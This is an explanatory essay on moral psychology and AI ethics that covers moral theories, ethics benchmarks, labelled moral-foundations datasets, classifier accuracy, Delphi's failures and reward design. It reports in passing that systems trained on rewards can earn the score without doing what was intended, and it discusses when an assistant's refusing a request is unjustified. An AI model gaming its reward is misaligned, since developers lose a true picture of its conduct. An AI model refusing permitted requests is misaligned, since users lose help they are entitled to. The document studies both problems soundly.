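Atari and colleagues cite a 1987 finding by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and others that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this violated purity practices concerning "death pollution". Suppose a man from such a family asks an AI assistant to book him a haircut and order a chicken curry four days after his father died. What the assistant should notice depends on which theory of moral psychology it is built on.

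| Theory | What the system looks for | What it finds in the son's request |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations theory | Signs of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity | A breach of purity, and perhaps disrespect for tradition |
| Dyadic morality | An agent, a vulnerable victim, and damage that somebody perceives | No obvious victim, unless the family believes that the dead father or the household suffers |
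| Morality as cooperation | Duties to kin and group, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fair division, respect for property | A mourner who fails to show commitment to his kin and community |
| Universal moral grammar | Who intended what, and whether a harm was a means or a side effect | Almost nothing, since he intends only a haircut and a meal |
| Contractualism | Principles that everyone affected could accept | A question about whether his mother and brothers could reasonably object to letting each mourner decide for himself |

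Dyadic morality, which the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray developed, is the simplest of these. *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) explains that in this theory people judge an act by how much harm an intentional agent seems to cause a vulnerable victim. A developer could then train a system to detect only perceived harm instead of five or six things. But perceived harm depends on the observer's beliefs, and a system that had no information about the family's beliefs would detect no harm in a haircut.

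The main dispute is over people who condemn an act while agreeing that it hurt nobody, as many did with Julie and Mark. Defenders of dyadic morality think these people do perceive harm, even if the story rules it out. Haidt thinks they bring up harm afterwards, when they look for a reason. If a defender counts every condemnation as proof of perceived harm, no case could refute the theory, so researchers need to measure perceived harm separately from condemnation.

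The theory of morality as cooperation starts from game theory, the mathematics of how people's choices affect one another. In *Mapping Morality with a Compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) used game theory to identify distinct types of cooperation and predicted that each would have its own moral domain. In four studies, answers to their questionnaire fitted the seven predicted domains, while answers to the original *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* did not fit its five. However, they had designed their questionnaire around those seven domains, and the older one had well-known faults. The theory also has no domain for purity, so a system built on it would have to explain the mourning rules by their use to the group. Even if that explains why the rules exist, it may have nothing to do with why the son's mother objects.

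The legal scholar John Mikhail modelled universal moral grammar on Chomsky's linguistics. According to this theory, people unconsciously break an act down into intentions, means and side effects, much as they break down a sentence. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) describes two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, a bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man, although one person dies and five live either way. The theory accounts for this because the man on the bridge is a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. A system that drives a car or allocates hospital beds might need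 that distinction, but the distinction doesn't help with the haircut example.

Contractualism began as a theory of what is right. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues have proposed that ordinary people reason in roughly this way, working out what everyone affected would agree to and using rules as shortcuts when that would take too long. Someone who walks to the front of a café queue to ask for a spoon breaks the rule about queuing, but nobody waiting would object to a principle that allows it. A system that reasoned like this could handle exceptions well, but it would have to predict other people's objections and decide which are reasonable, and most moral disagreements are about these questions.

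Aliman and Kester decline to pick a theory. They suggest that a machine-readable model of morality should have room for details about the agent, the action, the person it affects and the person judging it. A developer can then fill in whichever ethical framework a society chooses and revise it later, since any choice might be wrong. The person judging matters in the mourning case because an observant uncle and a secular friend would judge the same haircut differently.

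A developer can use several theories together if the system only needs to notice morally relevant considerations. When any theory flags something, the system has a reason to look more closely, and a false alarm usually does little harm. But the system also has to weigh what it notices, and a theory of how people reach judgements can't determine how much each consideration should count.

### What people condemn and what a system should refuse

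Even if nine in ten people in the son's town would condemn the haircut, that alone wouldn't justify refusing to book it. He may have left the religion, and it is his hair. He may also have lost track of the days, in which case he would be grateful for a brief reminder. An assistant that recognises purity concerns could offer one, while an assistant that doesn't would just make the booking. Likewise, most people in Dublin would presumably see nothing wrong with the haircut, but that doesn't show that the son owes his family nothing.

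A thirty-year-old woman might ask an assistant for help with a letter telling her father that she won't join the family business. Obedience to parents is one of the authority items on the MFQ-2, and average authority scores in Atari and colleagues' 19 countries ranged from 2.67 in Japan to 4.21 in Nigeria, on a scale from 1 to 5. If popular disapproval decided which requests the assistant refused, it might have to write the letter for a woman in Osaka and refuse to write it for a woman in Lagos, and the difference would be hard to justify to the woman in Lagos.

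The hospice scheduler had a better reason to defer, since the duty manager might need the nurse for another patient, whereas the father has no comparable claim to decide his adult daughter's career. Both cases involve "authority", and counting how many people would object to disobedience doesn't distinguish them. A system has to consider whether the person in charge has a right to decide and what the rule protects.

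Disapproval can still be a sign that an act hurts somebody in a way the developers overlooked. People who have to live with a system also have some claim to a say in how it behaves, and philosophers themselves test their theories against intuitions about cases. So a developer should treat widespread condemnation as evidence that an act is wrong, though good reasons can outweigh it.

Aliman and Kester point out that what people think they should do themselves can differ from what they want an AI system to do. They cite research in which people considered crashes involving self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes involving human drivers. So even a complete record of how people judge each other would not show what they want from a machine.

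### LaCroix and Luccioni on ethics benchmarks

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark is a dataset with a metric for scoring a system on it. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash: more people or fewer, the young or the old, pedestrians who cross legally or jaywalkers, people of higher or lower social status. A developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the average player's, but a high score would show only that the car's choices agree with the players'. The Moral Machine researchers were careful to present their data as descriptive, but several of them later used it in a proposal for a voting-based system of ethical decision-making.

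LaCroix and Luccioni also object to using moral dilemmas as test questions. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no right answer, to bring out tensions between theories, so a test made of them has no answer key. Philippa Foot, for example, was writing about abortion when she invented the trolley problem, and she used trolleys because readers have fewer settled feelings about them.

LaCroix and Luccioni are right about trolley problems, but many moral questions aren't dilemmas, and they accept that different ethical theories often recommend the same action. An examiner can fail an assistant that helps someone torment a neighbour for fun without first solving the trolley problem. Some tests also don't depend on a verdict about what to do. Under Zhu and Lazar's marking schemes, a model earns marks for identifying the relevant considerations, which philosophers can often agree on even when they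 disagree about what to do.

LaCroix and Luccioni make a more basic argument about moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions or customs. They say a benchmark needs correct answers to compare with, so anyone who builds one for ethics has assumed realism. Philosophers dispute that assumption. Emotivists think "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact, and error theorists think all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue only that AI researchers can't take realism for granted, not that it is false.

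They consider the reply that a benchmark might not need moral facts, since a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from zebras even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that the pictures of unicorns are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, an ethics benchmark measures conventions or preferences, and its makers should say so.

A better reply is that people who reject realism still make moral judgements. An emotivist can condemn torture and give a failing grade to a system that assists with it. She needs a standard she is prepared to defend to the people it affects, and she can have one without a theory of what makes moral claims true. A hospice can likewise test its scheduler against its published duties to patients. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept much of this, since they allow that researchers might benchmark social conventions. They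 object to calling a system "ethical" based on its score, and they worry that companies will use such claims to win trust they haven't earned. That worry is reasonable whether or not moral facts exist.

Their last argument, which would apply even if realism were true, is that a system may face endlessly many situations and no dataset covers all the rare ones. They point out that a chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, whereas a system that acts in the world can do real damage. This is a strong reason not to certify a system as ethical just because it passed a test, but it gives little support to the claim that testing is impossible. Driving tests don't cover every emergency either, and examiners still learn something from them.

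LaCroix and Luccioni would rather researchers discuss values than ethics, because values always belong to somebody and researchers then have to say whose they mean. They treat misalignment as a problem of delegation, which arises when a person hands a task to a system and either their objectives differ or one has information the other lacks. This is more precise than asking whether a system is ethical, but it leaves the moral question open, because a system could exactly match the values of a cruel owner.

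### Designing for people who disagree

In *The Implications of Diverse Human Moral Foundations* (2022), Telkamp and Anderson expect people to consider an AI system's decisions ethical to the extent that those decisions fit their own moral foundations. If that is true, no single set of answers will satisfy everyone. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to design a system for people who disagree. It can present the range of reasonable views, adapt to a particular user or community, or mirror the distribution of views in a population.

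Presenting the range of views works well for advice. If the son asks whether he ought to wait until the ten days are over, the assistant can explain how an observant relative, a reform-minded one and a secular friend might each see it, and leave the decision to him. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that is already a moral judgement. A list can also make a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. And presenting a range isn't enough when an agent has to choose an action, as it often does, for example when the hospice scheduler is dealing with a man in pain.

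Adapting to the user means finding out whether this son keeps the mourning rules. That suits choices that are mainly the user's own business, but it requires knowing the person, and group membership is a poor substitute. On Davis and colleagues' evidence, a developer who guessed people's views on authority from their conservatism would do worse with Black Americans than with White Americans. Knowing whether a Swede lives in a city or a village would hardly help. National averages also hide wide differences between individuals. In Atari and colleagues' South African sample, the average purity score was 3.40, with a standard deviation of 0.94, so perhaps a third of respondents scored below 2.5 or above 4.3.

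A system that adapts to its user may also just repeat the user's opinions or help a cruel user be cruel, so it needs some limits that no user can switch off. Adapting to a community can instead disadvantage dissenters. For example, the son's relatives might want the assistant to refuse him. Telkamp and Anderson suggest a milder form of adaptation, moral reframing, in which the system explains a decision in terms of the listener's own moral foundations. The decision can then stay the same for everyone, although a system that was good at this could also persuade people to accept bad decisions.

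Mirroring the population means that if 70% of people would approve of an act and 30% would object, the system approves in about 70% of its answers. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but when someone needs help, chance would decide the answer, and two sons with the same request could get opposite responses. In a hospice, some patients would get a nurse and others would wait because the public was divided.

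A system that mirrors a population's moral judgments also copies its prejudices, and someone has to choose the population. The data for mirroring the whole world are poor, since purity scores don't compare well between countries. Language models' own answers also already lean towards some cultures.

Developers can combine these approaches, and it is sensible to choose between them according to who bears the consequences. The haircut mostly affects the son, so the assistant can follow his wishes and describe other views if he asks. An unapproved night visit affects the man in pain, the nurse and any patient who might need her next. The hospice therefore has to commit to one policy on such visits and be able to justify it to all of them, including those who would have chosen a different one.

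## Turning moral psychology into labelled data

A hospice may decide that its scheduler should respond to pain, but the scheduler still has to recognise a message about pain. Developers often teach this with labelled data, meaning texts that people have marked with the moral concerns they see in them. A classifier may need thousands of examples, more than the psychologists' questionnaires and vignettes provide, so researchers have built word lists, collections of labelled posts and, more recently, labelled conversations.

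### Word lists

The simplest method is to count words. The 2009 Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words that its authors associated with each foundation, with separate lists for virtues such as care and vices such as harm. A program scores a text by counting how often words from each list occur in it. This takes little computation, and anyone can check why a text got its score.

To build an extended version of the dictionary, researchers relied on the public's judgement instead of their own, asking people to highlight passages in news articles that expressed a foundation. The Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* describes the resulting list of 3,270 words, each with the probability that readers highlighted it for each foundation. One word can therefore count partly towards several foundations. The dictionary's results for whole news outlets were plausible, with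 more loyalty and authority language in Breitbart, on the far right, and more care and fairness language in The Huffington Post, on the left.

Errors partly cancel out over thousands of articles, but not in a single message. If somebody writes "I could never hurt you", a program with "hurt" on its harm list counts the sentence as harm. Many researchers merge care and harm into one foundation, which would make the label correct, but only by accident, since the program would label "my knee hurts" the same way. And if the daughter who wrote to the hospice said that her father "can't settle and keeps calling out", the program might find no harm words. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) call such word lists incomplete and fragile.

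### Labelled posts and conversations

People can take in a whole sentence, so researchers asked them to label whole texts. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) collected 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Thirteen undergraduates at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions, and at least three of them read each tweet. They could choose any of ten labels (a virtue and a vice for each foundation) or mark the tweet as non-moral.

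Moral language was rare even on these subjects, so the team didn't choose tweets purely at random. For each subject and each of the ten categories, it took the 500 tweets whose wording came closest to a few typical words for that category, then added 500 others. A tweet that expressed a moral concern in unusual words was less likely to be selected, so the corpus has some of the same gaps as the word lists.

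A later corpus contains 17,886 Reddit comments on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Six trained coders labelled the comments, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality as the MFQ-2 does.

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) built *The Moral Integrity Corpus* from conversations with chatbots. They took questions from a Reddit forum, kept those with moral and opinionated words, and put them to three chatbots of the time. Three crowd workers read each reply, and each worker wrote a "rule of thumb" about what was right or wrong with it. The workers also judged which moral foundations the rule involved, how serious it would be to break it, and how many people worldwide would agree with it.

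In one example from the corpus, a chatbot says it smokes marijuana to relax and that this helps its anxiety. One rule for this reply, based on authority, is that breaking the law is wrong. Another, based on liberty, is that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. The corpus keeps both rules, whereas the Commonsense Norm Bank, for example, pairs everyday situations with verdicts.

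The table compares these collections. For news, Twitter and Reddit, it gives the lowest and highest agreement scores among the five foundations, taken from *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025). The Moral Integrity Corpus uses a different measure, which also covers the workers' other ratings.

| Collection | What people labelled | Who labelled it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended dictionary | 54,867 passages from about 8,000 news articles | 654 crowd workers | 0.33 to 0.44 |
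| Twitter corpus | 35,108 tweets | 13 trained undergraduates | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Reddit corpus | 17,886 comments | 6 trained coders | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 99,000 rules about 38,000 chatbot exchanges | 186 crowd workers | 0.42 to 0.72 (different measure) |

### How much the labellers agreed

In the first three rows, a score of 0 means that pairs of labellers gave the same yes-or-no answer half the time, and 1 means they always did. The news readers' score of 0.33 for care means that pairs agreed about two-thirds of the time. Training seems to improve agreement, although the texts also differed.

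When a foundation is rare, these scores make labellers look more consistent than they are. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, purity scored 0.91, meaning that pairs of labellers agreed about 95% of the time. But labellers rarely marked purity. If each had marked 3% of the tweets at random, pairs would still have agreed on about 94%, nearly always because neither had marked the tweet. Another measure, kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and for purity it was only 0.28. Hoover and colleagues consider agreement reasonably high after adjusting for rare labels. For purity, though, kappa is more informative, because a developer needs to know whether people agree on which tweets express it.

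Agreement also varied with the subject of the tweets. For authority, kappa was 0.54 on Black Lives Matter tweets and about zero on tweets from the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died in police custody. The team regards moral sentiment as subjective, so it had told labellers not to put agreement ahead of their own judgement. Low agreement therefore partly reflects the subjectivity of moral language, not only careless labelling.

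However, a classifier normally needs one answer per tweet. The team used a majority vote but counted half the votes as a majority. On the election tweets, most of which had four labellers, about 61% of the labels decided by an even number of people were exact ties. In many of these cases, two people saw a moral concern and two did not, and the corpus recorded the concern as present.

### How a classifier learns from the labels

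Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, trained a separate classifier for each virtue and vice, using tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts. Each classifier began as a copy of the small language model BERT-base. The purity classifier, for example, runs a post through BERT, and a small added network turns the resulting activation into a probability that the post expresses purity. If the labellers marked the post as expressing purity and the classifier gave a probability of 0.2, training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. Training went through the posts five times.

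Because most posts don't express purity, a classifier could do well in training by never predicting it. The team prevented this by giving rare labels more weight. If 10 posts in 100 express purity, an error on one of those 10 counts nine times as much as an error on one of the other 90.

This procedure doesn't require a definition of purity. The classifier learns which wording goes with the label, including any mistakes the labellers make consistently. For instance, the Reddit coders hadn't separated virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues did so with software that scores positive and negative emotion. That software could label an angry defence of loyalty as betrayal.

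### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose that 10 of 100 posts concern sanctity, and a classifier flags 12 posts, 6 of them correctly. It has wrongly flagged 6 posts, missed 4 and correctly left 84 alone, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really concern sanctity, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of sanctity posts that the classifier finds, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. The usual score, F1, combines them and is low if either is low:

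F1 = (2 × 0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 + 0.60) ≈ 0.55

The program that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0.

F1 can also mislead. Some papers report "macro" F1, which averages the F1 for posts that concern sanctity with the F1 for posts that don't. The same classifier scores 0.94 on posts that don't, because they are common and easy to get right, and this raises its macro F1 to 0.74. The F1 for sanctity also rises when more of the posts concern it. If half the posts did, and the classifier still found 60% of them and wrongly flagged one in 15 of the others, its F1 for sanctity would be 0.72. This makes scores from different collections hard to compare.

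### Results on familiar and unfamiliar text

In Hoover and colleagues' early results for the Twitter corpus, a classifier that used word counts from the original dictionary had an F1 of 0.30 on purity, and a small neural network reached 0.41. Both did much better at deciding whether a tweet had any moral content, with F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.80 respectively.

MoralBERT's best version averaged 0.48 across ten virtues and vices on held-out posts from the same sources it had trained on. GPT-4, a general-purpose model given only a prompt with short definitions, averaged 0.31. But MoralBERT lost this advantage when the team trained it on Twitter and Reddit and tested it on Facebook posts about vaccination, where it scored 0.24 and GPT-4 scored 0.25. MoralBERT's macro scores fell less steeply, from 0.73 to 0.55. Part of the difficulty was the Facebook posts themselves, on which the labellers' kappa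 was only 0.32.

Moral language varies by subject, which helps explain the drop. Hoover and colleagues point out that Freddie Gray's name probably has a different moral meaning in Black Lives Matter tweets than in All Lives Matter tweets. A classifier can learn the name as a cue without learning anything about harm or authority. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) presents Tomea, a method for comparing the moral language a classifier has learned in different domains. Researchers can use it to look for critical mistakes before reusing a classifier in another domain.

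Prompting has since become the better option for unfamiliar text. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 16 datasets and tested asking a model about all five foundations together, rather than one at a time as earlier researchers had done. On Reddit comments, this raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. To find out why, they went back to asking about one foundation at a time but gave the model its predictions for the other four, and scores rose by about as much. The model apparently classifies a comment more accurately for one foundation, such as loyalty, when it can use its predictions for others, such as authority. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasons brought no significant further gain.

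They then compared this prompt with Mformer, the set of classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues had trained on tweets, news and Reddit comments. Mformer did better on those three sources, but the prompt did better on all the unfamiliar material, including rules of thumb and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, except for a set of longer arguments. Training GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 labelled examples didn't reliably help, since the prompted model without this training was still best in 12 of 20 comparisons.

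The vignettes are particularly relevant to a system like the hospice scheduler because they describe acts without commenting on them. With the MoVa prompt, GPT-4o-mini made only one error in deciding which vignettes concerned liberty. This is encouraging, but the vignettes were written to be unusually clear, and the model may have seen them in pretraining, since Clifford and colleagues published them in 2015.

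### Choosing the right answers

Two 2025 papers by Skórski and Landowska show how much a score can depend on how researchers turn people's labels into an answer key. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, published in July, found that prompted models missed much of the moral content in posts. A classifier fine-tuned on tweets had F1 scores on other tweets from 0.67 for sanctity to 0.79 for care. One trained on Reddit comments scored 0.51 to 0.70 on tweets, while Claude Sonnet 4, with only a prompt, scored 0.42 to 0.67. The August paper found that models typically ranked in the top quarter of human labellers and missed far less than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of the sanctity cases in Reddit comments in the July paper and 8% in the August one.

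The main change from July to August was in how the correct labels were decided. In July, a comment counted as a case of sanctity if any one coder had marked it. In August, the researchers estimated how reliable each coder was and worked out how likely each label was to be correct. On average, the Reddit coders caught about 45% of sanctity cases and wrongly marked about 4% of other comments. If one comment in ten concerns sanctity, a comment marked by one of three coders has about a 31% chance of concerning sanctity, and a comment marked by two has about a 90% chance. Many of the cases counted as misses for the model in July were probably comments that only one coder had marked.

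The August method is more sensible than trusting every stray label, but it assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, and people with the same training may well overlook the same things. It also treats the model as one more labeller, so the model's answers help determine the reference labels used to score it. This matters most for the news passages, which averaged fewer than two human labels each.

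Models also raise more false alarms than people do. Across all foundations and collections, they wrongly flagged 16% of texts that did not concern a given foundation, compared with 10% for people, but they missed 19% of those that did, compared with 53%. At those rates, if 10 of 100 posts concerned sanctity, a model would flag about 23 and be right about 8. That may be a good trade for a scheduler that only has to look more closely at a flagged message, but it would be a poor one for a system that refused requests based on a flag alone.

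Some of these false alarms may be real moral content that people overlooked. Skorski and Landowska had an expert review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the labellers, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. But in one of their examples, Claude marked an angry comment about a therapist who broke a confidence for all five foundations. It included sanctity on the grounds that confidentiality is sacred, which stretches a foundation that the theory ties to disgust and disease. With Chen and colleagues' prompt, the model similarly assigned two foundations to four of 30 items in the original *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. For an item about laws ensuring fair treatment above all, it marked authority as well as fairness. The item may be ambiguous, or the model may have reacted to the words "government" and "laws".

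Newer models may score higher than those in the 2025 tests. But labellers disagree about half the cases of sanctity, so a higher score on sanctity may only mean that a model more closely matches one way of settling their disagreements.

### What the labels leave out

Park (2023), in *Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning*, concludes that moral rhetoric is seldom explicit in text. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, trained a model to place similar tweets close together. The moral foundations formed visible clusters only when the model learned from human labels as well as the tweets. Even then, betrayal tweets and subversion tweets lay almost as close to each other as tweets within each category did.

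The small model Park and colleagues used needed human labels to tell the foundations apart, and they conclude that models need such labels. However, GPT-4o-mini can name the foundations in a text without being trained on them. Labelled collections may now be more useful for testing large models than for training them.

A person's values are harder still to recover from what they write. In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), Brendan Kennedy and colleagues paired 107,798 Facebook status updates with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* scores of the 2,691 people who wrote them. They could identify people's moral concerns from their language, but more accurately for some foundations than for others. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis, used a dictionary of moral words. People more concerned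 with care and purity used more virtue words, while people more concerned with authority used fewer vice words.

A count of moral words can misrepresent what somebody cares about. Respect for authority, for example, may show up partly in what a person doesn't post. A developer who used labelled posts to work out a community's values would give too much weight to the concerns its members write about.

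Most of the labelled text is also in English and comes from social media or American news. Even the Reddit comments on French politics come from English-language forums. A classifier trained to detect purity concerns in tweets about hate speech and #MeToo has had little chance to learn why a haircut four days after a father's death might upset a Brahmin family. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets and theories lean towards Western moral traditions.

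The labellers' values may also affect the labels. Ten of the 13 people who labelled the Twitter corpus described themselves as liberal to some degree, and two as conservative. Only a quarter of the Moral Integrity Corpus's workers leaned conservative. On a scale from 0 to 5, the Twitter labellers' average purity score was 1.46, compared with about 2.1 for a politically moderate American, and their average authority score was 1.96, compared with about 2.8. These figures don't prove that the labels are biased, because someone who cares little about purity can still recognise it in a tweet. Hoover and colleagues published the labellers' scores so that others could investigate, but two conservatives are too few to show how conservatives generally would have labelled the same tweets.

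## Training a system to use moral knowledge

A classifier can flag the daughter's message as a report of suffering, but her father may still be in pain until morning unless the flag affects the rota. Developers have tried to connect such judgments to action using explicit rules, people's verdicts, rewards, and explanations of why some conduct is better than other conduct.

| Route | What developers supply | What happens | Typical failure |
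|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit structure | Rules, definitions, factors to weigh | A program works out each judgement from them | Nobody anticipated the case |
| Collected verdicts | Many situations, each with people's judgement of it | A model learns to predict the judgement | The model copies the labellers' views, and a verdict isn't an action |
| Reward | A score for each action or answer | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | The system earns the score without doing what the developers wanted |
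| Reasons | Examples and documents that explain good conduct | A model learns the explanations along with the conduct | The lesson holds in some settings and not in others |

Developers can combine these. A current assistant may learn from written explanations first and from rewards afterwards.

### Explicit rules and models of judgement

Besides a fixed rule about pain scores, the hospice could give its scheduler an ontology, a formal description of the people and things in the hospice and how they relate. The scheduler could then work out that a deputy manager may approve a visit when the duty manager can't. Anyone can read such a system, find the line responsible for a bad decision and change it. But the scheduler can only use facts in the form it expects, and the daughter's message didn't include a pain score.

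Rules also need exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how people handle exceptions to the familiar rule against cutting in line. They wrote 25 scenarios set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and asked 301 people whether it was OK for the person in each scenario to cut. In the deli scenarios, one customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich.

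Participants also rated, on a scale from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off the line-cutter and the people at the front, middle and back of the line would be. Then they rated how things would go if everyone in the same situation cut in. The team calls this last question universalization and treats it as a form of the contractualist reasoning that Levine had proposed earlier.

No simple rule fitted people's judgments about cutting in line. Approval varied by degrees across scenarios, whereas a rule of "don't cut" would have made it low in all of them. The rule "you may cut unless you want what the line is for" also failed, because it treats the diabetic and the sandwich customer alike. Of all the ratings, answers to "what if everyone did this?" tracked people's verdicts most closely. How much the line-cutter stood to gain seemed to make no difference.

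The team then turned these findings into a model that a machine could in principle run. It extends the CP-net, an older way of representing preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. For the dropped spoon, with made-up numbers, the new model would work like this:

1. It takes in the scenario: the location is a deli, and the reason for cutting is a dropped spoon.
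2. It estimates the effects. People in line lose a few seconds, say −2, and if everyone who dropped a spoon did the same, the result would be −1.
3. It looks up the preferred verdict for those estimates. With losses this small, the verdict is that cutting is acceptable.

The model can also skip the estimates and go straight from the scenario to a verdict. Awad and colleagues use this shortcut to represent quick, rule-based judgement, and the full sequence to represent slow deliberation. They think people took the shortcut at the airport, where verdicts differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison used only four reasons for cutting in line at each location, and the reasons mostly differed between locations. People may have been responding to the reasons rather than to the airport.

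Universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, suits automated systems fairly well. A scheduler running in hundreds of hospices will make the same exception whenever the same facts come up, while a nurse coordinator who bends the protocol once makes only one. The question "What if every hospice did this tonight?" is therefore close to a literal description of the scheduler's decision.

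However, this is more a design for a system than a working one. Awad and colleagues tested which ratings depended on which features of the scenarios, but reported no test of whether the finished network could predict verdicts on new ones. They also compared seven ratings across every pair of 25 scenarios, which takes 2,100 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 105 of those would look significant even if the reasons for cutting made no difference. And people supplied the estimates in the study, whereas a scheduler would have to do the hard part itself, working out how much worse off a night visit would leave the other patients.

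### Delphi and its 1.7 million verdicts

Delphi's developers took the opposite approach and gave it no general principles. "Don't kill" needs exceptions for self-defence, spiders and killing time, and nobody can list them all. The developers hoped that a model would learn both the rule and its exceptions from enough examples. The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021 with a public website where anyone could type in an action and get a verdict.

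Delphi began as T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model. The developers trained it on common-sense questions and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank, for which they assembled 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations from five crowdsourced collections. For each input, Delphi gave one of three labels (good, bad or discretionary) and a short comment such as "It's ok".

Social media users began posting Delphi's mistakes almost immediately (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*). The Delphi team changed the website to make clear that the system was only a research demonstration, and updated the software to stop racist and sexist verdicts. An early version answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought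 it should be illegal. If a system gives one verdict per input, its verdict has to favour one of those groups, and the update only moved Delphi's from the second group to the first.

To find out what principles Delphi had learned, Fraser and colleagues adapted the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* for it. Delphi agreed with every statement in the second part, so they had to measure how consistently it rejected mildly opposing statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history". On their scoring, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest.

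That ranking resembles the morality of young, educated, liberal Americans, who probably did much of the labelling. Some of the datasets recorded almost nothing about their workers, so the team had to rely on general surveys of people who do such work. The improvised scoring also partly measures how Delphi responds to words like "sometimes" and "rarely". The broad ranking is believable, but the scores are not directly comparable with a person's.

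Results from other tests fit the ranking poorly. Someone who cares mostly about harm and fairness will often tolerate harmless taboo acts, but Delphi condemned all five it was given, including a family eating their dead dog. It also condemned 11 of 16 acts from the Moral Foundations Vignettes that are odd but not immoral, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. Delphi had learned much more about what people disapprove of than about whether their disapproval is moral.

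The system's answers were also inconsistent. It rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to a society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong. Like most people, it approved of diverting the runaway trolley and disapproved of pushing the man, but it had disagreed with every questionnaire item that allowed harm for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues suspect that it was responding to the violence of the phrase "push him". People are inconsistent too, but the team argues that we might forgive a person for this and expect more of a policy, and software that gives thousands of people their answers is more like a policy.

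Critics of Delphi also tested it with excuses for wrongdoing. It handled euphemisms fairly well, but it accepted almost every prompt that said the wrongdoing served a higher purpose or that somebody else was responsible. A scheduler with that weakness could leave the man in pain and judge this acceptable because the protocol required it.

A more basic criticism is that no test can confirm a disputed moral verdict, whereas a program that looks for tumours can learn from scans that doctors have confirmed with a biopsy. Developers who remove racist verdicts are correcting the public's judgements by their own standard. They are right to do so, but the system then no longer simply describes what people think, and the developers should explain the standard they used. A model that learned its verdicts in 2021 will also keep giving them after people have changed their minds, unless someone retrains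 it.

Delphi only judged sentences. Later researchers used scores from models that give moral verdicts to train or restrain another system that takes actions. The artificial conscience in the MACHIAVELLI games is an example. Meanwhile, general-purpose assistants took over answering moral questions, with post-training to shape both what they say and what they do.

### Rewarding moral behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can depend on the system's actions, so this method can train conduct directly, but choosing the score is difficult.

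*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares two choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray, over and over. Betrayal pays better in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The first kind of reward comes from earlier work by Tennant and colleagues:

Reward = payoff in the game + 0.5 × moral score for the action

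Suppose that cooperating with a cooperative partner earns 3 points and betraying one earns 4, and that the moral score for such a betrayal is −3. The betrayal is then worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and cooperation becomes the better choice. The second kind of reward ignores whether the action was moral and scores the reasoning behind it:

Reward = payoff in the game + 0.5 × score for the reasoning

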